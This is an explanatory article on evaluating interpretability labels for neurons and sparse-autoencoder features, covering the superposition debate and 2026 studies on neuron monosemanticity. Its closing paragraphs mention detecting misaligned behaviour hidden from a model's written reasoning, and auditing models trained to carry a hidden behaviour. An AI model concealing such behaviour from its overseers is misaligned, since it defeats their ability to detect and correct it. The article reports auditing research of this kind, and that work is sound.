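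Some scores do pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, using images. Two scores it proposed, and an additional one called TAPAScore, clearly separated the trained autoencoders from both. But another score, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

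### Scores that change from run to run

A unit's score can also depend on which examples the program draws. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored autoencoder features in two language models, changing one choice at a time. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. For simulation, this share was 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other when they reworded the labels, but about zero in both when they drew new activating examples from the same texts.

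Detection was the steadiest test overall, but it reached only 0.18 and 0.07 when the examples changed. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores changed much less, so reporting only averages would hide the problem. Someone who picks the best-labelled features to study or edit would be choosing largely by luck.

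Even a stable score reflects both how interpretable a unit is and how well a model wrote and tested its label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, note that these are hard to separate.

### Five tests, from cheap to expensive

The following order puts the cheaper tests first, so that most bad labels fail before anyone has to retrain or edit a model.

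1. **New inputs.** Collect inputs that played no part in writing the label. Include weak and strong activations as well as random inputs, and have a person or model predict the unit's response from the label alone. In our example, about 45 of 50 new firings would fit the label, so this test would reveal little wrong with it.

2. **Near misses.** Collect inputs that fit the label without looking at the unit's activations. Of 50 such inputs in our example, the unit would fire on about 11, and the label would clearly be too broad. Also try inputs that separate features which usually occur together, such as a human for "2 legs" and "feathers", and inputs that activate units with similar labels, as EleutherAI suggests.

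3. **A second dataset.** Repeat the tests on another collection, and with a new draw from the first. If the label fails only on a very different collection, such as computer code, it may just need a qualification. Failure on similar texts is more worrying. Van der Ben and colleagues found unstable scores even between two collections of general web text. They suggest treating a reliability below 0.5 as poor.

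4. **A random baseline.** Choose one that matches the claim. To show that a label belongs to a particular unit, score it on random units as well. To show that a unit reflects training, label units in a copy of the model with random weights. To show that one way of dividing up a layer is better than another, include random directions. Report the baseline's score beside the label's.

5. **An intervention.** For an output-side label, change the unit's activation and look for the specific effect the label describes. Make the same change to random units, and to units whose activity tracks the same concept. Interventions need baselines too: on a test of whether editing features can change one fact about a city and leave others alone, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72.

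## Whether single neurons are the right thing to label

A label can pass all five tests and still be of little use if neurons are the wrong part of the model to describe. Much of the field came to believe they were and moved to sparse autoencoders. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellows programme argued that the field had given up on neurons too early, and within weeks critics were checking their numbers.

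Doubts about labelling single neurons started with polysemantic units. The most famous is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cat face" misses the cars, and a phrase broad enough to cover both would also fit many images that don't activate the neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where asking for one description of a polysemantic neuron tends to produce a vague generalisation.

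### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations. Features in this sense are the things a network keeps track of, such as dogs or Mondays. The blog post *the shape of thoughts* illustrates the idea with three arrows in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next. Let the two axes be two neurons, and let the arrows stand for dogs, Mondays and copper:

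$$d_{\text{dog}} = (1,\ 0), \quad d_{\text{Monday}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_{\text{copper}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

To find out which feature is present, a later layer multiplies the two activations by an arrow's coordinates and adds up the products. It does this for each arrow, then applies a ReLU. These are the totals before the ReLU:

| Text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog total | Monday total | Copper total |
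|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Monday | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Copper | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and Monday | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A text about only one of the three features gives the right answer, because the ReLU removes the negative totals. A text about a dog on a Monday gives only 0.5 for each of those two features, and if a text mentions all three, the activations cancel and the information is lost. This interference causes few errors when features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that mention any of them mention more than one.

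Neuron 1's lowest activations occur equally on Mondays and on copper. Forcing it to −1, with neuron 2 at 0, gives both a total of 0.5, so the neuron also promotes two unrelated things.

But if we treat the positive and negative activations of each neuron in this example as two separate "poles", three of the four poles each respond to a single feature. A network that represents slightly more features than it has neurons could therefore have mostly readable poles, while one that represents many more would have few. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network from Anthropic that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, or about 13 features per neuron.

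### Undoing the packing, and what it costs

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It turns a vector of activations $x$ into features $f$, then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for having many features active. In the example, the three arrows could be the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, with every bias at zero. A text about Mondays then gives $f = (0, 1, 0)$, and each feature can have a one-word label. A text about a dog on a Monday gives $f = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so the two correct features are active, but the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original.

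In a 2023 blinded rating, the median feature scored 12 out of 14 and the median neuron 0, which made features a persuasive alternative to neurons. However, errors in the rebuilt vector can seriously damage a model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when vectors rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time replaced the originals in a language model, its performance usually fell to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate extrapolates from scaling curves, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find.

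*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that one autoencoder feature may split into several, or absorb cases that belong to another, so autoencoder features can be polysemantic too. Using an autoencoder to follow a model through its training also takes extra computation, because the autoencoder has to be updated as the model changes.

An autoencoder feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, and a direction need not have one fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. These results show that a direction can behave this way, but Hewitt trained the vectors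 to do so, and the results don't show how often autoencoder features do. The same concern applies to neurons, since a neuron adds its output vector at varying strengths.

### Two hundred neurons for choosing a verb

One argument for autoencoders was that explaining a behaviour with neurons takes far too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from January 2026, found that this conclusion depended on what researchers counted as neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. The BERT study that found patterns in random directions as often as in "neurons" also used coordinates of a layer's output vector, so it is weaker evidence about feed-forward neurons than it seems.

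The new comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard test of whether verbs agree with their subjects:

1. Take pairs of unfinished sentences that need different verbs, such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is).
2. Estimate how much each neuron affects the choice, using
$$\text{Attr}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$
where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences and $m$ is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.
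3. Choose the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit.
4. Fix every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and measure $m$ again. Then fix the circuit instead and leave the rest alone.

Fixing a unit at its average is called mean ablation. Setting it to zero is simpler, but may put the model into a state that it never reaches on real text. With $m(C)$ for the model when only the circuit works normally, $m(M)$ for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

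$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Completeness is the same fraction measured with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model favours the right verb by 4 points and the fully ablated model favours neither verb. If the circuit alone favours the right verb by 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the model favours the right verb by 0.2 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

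Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The researchers closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features by using a better approximation for the second step. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Another task asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons linked the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

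These results remove a practical reason for preferring autoencoders, but they don't show that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and a neuron that helps with it may do something unrelated in other texts.

### Was the early evidence misread?

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that became the standard example of superposition. In it, a car feature appeared to spread across several unrelated dog neurons, where later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread across neurons and then retrieved.

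Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Cammarata trained a version with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several neurons for particular cars. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts.

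The result seems to conflict with the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found none of the newer image models easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. However, the two studies used different models and different tests. Running the 2023 test on Cammarata's retrained network would show whether outsiders can predict its neurons' behaviour any better.

Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, although "diy" connects them.

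A preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The figures come from different models, tools and standards, so comparing them doesn't show how much neurons have changed.

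Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how weak activations are treated, how deep the layer is, and what counts as one thing. Closely related idioms in two languages, for example, could count as one thing or two. As with the Titanic neuron, including weak activations mostly adds related topics. For strong activations alone, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Even the 90% figure is strong evidence against packing as heavy as 400 features in 30 neurons. It doesn't rule out light packing, which still left three quarters of the poles clean in the example with dogs, Mondays and copper.

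### What Goodfire measured

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each feed-forward layer into many blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to a few of them.

In the first test, a large-scale ablation, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts at every step, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss was 2.00 before, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token falls from 13.5% to 12.8%. As Bushnaq pointed out for autoencoders, even a small rise in loss may correspond to a large amount of training.

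A label that fits only strong activations would be good enough if the weak ones hardly affected the output. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. But Oikarinen and Weng found that in the image classifier ResNet-50, the 10% of images with the highest activations accounted for only 31% of a unit's effect. How much weak activations matter may therefore depend on the type of model. An average over ordinary text could also hide the importance of weak activations to a rare behaviour.

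In the second test, the researchers looked for separate functions within a neuron. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping activations by how the network uses them is better than grouping them by how similar the texts look, because the similarity of two texts doesn't determine whether the activations have the same effect.

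The third test evaluated labels that AI agents wrote after running experiments on each neuron. A model that saw only the label was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fired from random passages, but even the overly broad label in the previous section would score about 93% on this task. Using near misses instead of random passages would make the test much harder.

The simulation result is more informative. Like OpenAI's replacement test, the simulation test replaces the neuron's real activations with ones predicted from its label. Switching the neuron off does some damage that can be repaired, and the score is the share of that repairable damage that the simulated activations repair. The score was 73% for strong activations, and the result doesn't cover weaker ones. If switching a neuron off did 100 units of damage, of which 80 could be repaired, the simulated activations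 would have repaired about 58. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with the neuron's activations, because a label scores well only if it captures activations that the rest of the model uses.

Models could also use the labels to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. As in other generation tests, a label that is too narrow could score just as well as an accurate one.

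All these figures depend on the texts used to produce them. In a November 2026 post asking which texts Goodfire had used, testingthewaters argued that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected in a new situation, and suggested that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The label of a neuron that responds to Colorado may add very little when the prompt is an article about Colorado, but it would add more when the prompt is designed to trick the model.

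### How many neurons one prediction needs

A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first of Goodfire's tests on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons still rose, because the models grew faster than the share fell:

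| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if each of those neurons had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand how a model predicted one word. But preserving the whole prediction is a demanding goal. The verb study needed only about 200 neurons because its goal was narrower, to explain why the model gave a higher probability to one verb form than to another.

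The group also found that Goodfire's percentage omits the neurons in a shared expert that processes every token. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit, which is still sparse, but less so than 7.8%.

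Another objection is that the router may make expert neurons look selective. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but they only receive the tokens that the router sends them. The group took two mixture-of-experts models and sorted the same tokens with k-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The objection may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, but the group has not run this check there. They plan a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%.

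### Unrelated inputs, one output

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that the neuron adds "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Transluce's input-side label for the neuron doesn't include "John".

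A neuron can only add multiples of one fixed output vector to the residual stream, the internal vector that every layer reads from and adds to. When its activation is negative, it adds the opposite of that vector. The "John" neuron works through negative activations, so reading the tokens that its output vector promotes would also miss its function.

On this view, it is better to ask whether a neuron's output contains one concept or several. Superposition predicts mixtures, such as neuron 1 promoting Mondays and copper together. In Shone and Dunlap's sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They interpreted the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens averages how changes at one layer affect later layers over many positions in text, and some positions add enough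 noise to corrupt the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The 1% figure would exclude any mixtures that the lens failed to show.

Whether this makes the neuron monosemantic depends on what counts as a concept. The Gospel writer and the password tool share only a name. "John" is a good label for the neuron's output, but someone who used the neuron to detect discussion of hacking would get false positives from text about the Bible. Tigges and colleagues also say that the choice of what counts as one concept can decide whether a neuron is polysemantic, and they accept that some neurons really are. The disagreement is easier to settle if each side states whether it is judging the neuron by its inputs, its outputs or both.

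Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to labelling single neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it more reasonable to interpret output vectors from different layers in the same way. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so ablating one neuron at a time would miss most of those involved. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

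Changing a neuron's activation is another way to test its role. The *Neuron Persona Library* records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 feed-forward neurons pushed up and, separately, down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up.

These pushes were extreme. At the strongest setting, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer, and the strength was reduced only if the reply was incoherent. Hewitt's results are a reason not to assume that a neuron has the same effect at its normal strength. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies also changed when the same question was processed in a different batch, which should not matter, although 536 of 580 clear personas survived a check with three batch arrangements.

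### From readable neurons to a readable model

Neurons could be readable even if models use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, since in Llama-3.1-8B its 4,096 numbers have to carry the outputs of 458,752 neurons. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Finally, she cites a method for breaking a model's weights into parts, which found fewer working parts in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. This last argument is persuasive only if the method finds all the parts.

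If Linsefors is right, the labels may be clean even though the connections between neurons are not. The direct connection from neuron $i$ to a later neuron $j$ is the inner product of $i$'s output vector and $j$'s input vector. With so many vectors in 4,096 dimensions, many of these products will differ from zero by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Two components that are never active together can still have a strong connection that looks like part of a mechanism. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

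Autoencoders don't avoid this problem, because even perfect features would have to pass information through the same residual stream. Tracing circuits on particular inputs avoids much of it, since inactive neurons contribute nothing, but the resulting explanation covers only those inputs.

Some of the largest research teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*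 (2025). Lindsey presents the change as a response to urgent safety needs, not as a judgement about neurons. But it means that researchers will increasingly judge a unit by whether its label helps with a practical task.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried neurons on several such tasks. They chose each neuron using the passages that activate it most, its automated description and what it adds to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features also often do worse than trained methods, so this disadvantage is not specific to neurons. The neurons' output vectors steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

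A classifier has to be trained on examples of what it is supposed to find, and an auditor looking for an unknown problem has none. Shone and Dunlap studied models that had been trained further to give them a hidden behaviour. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find the behaviour.
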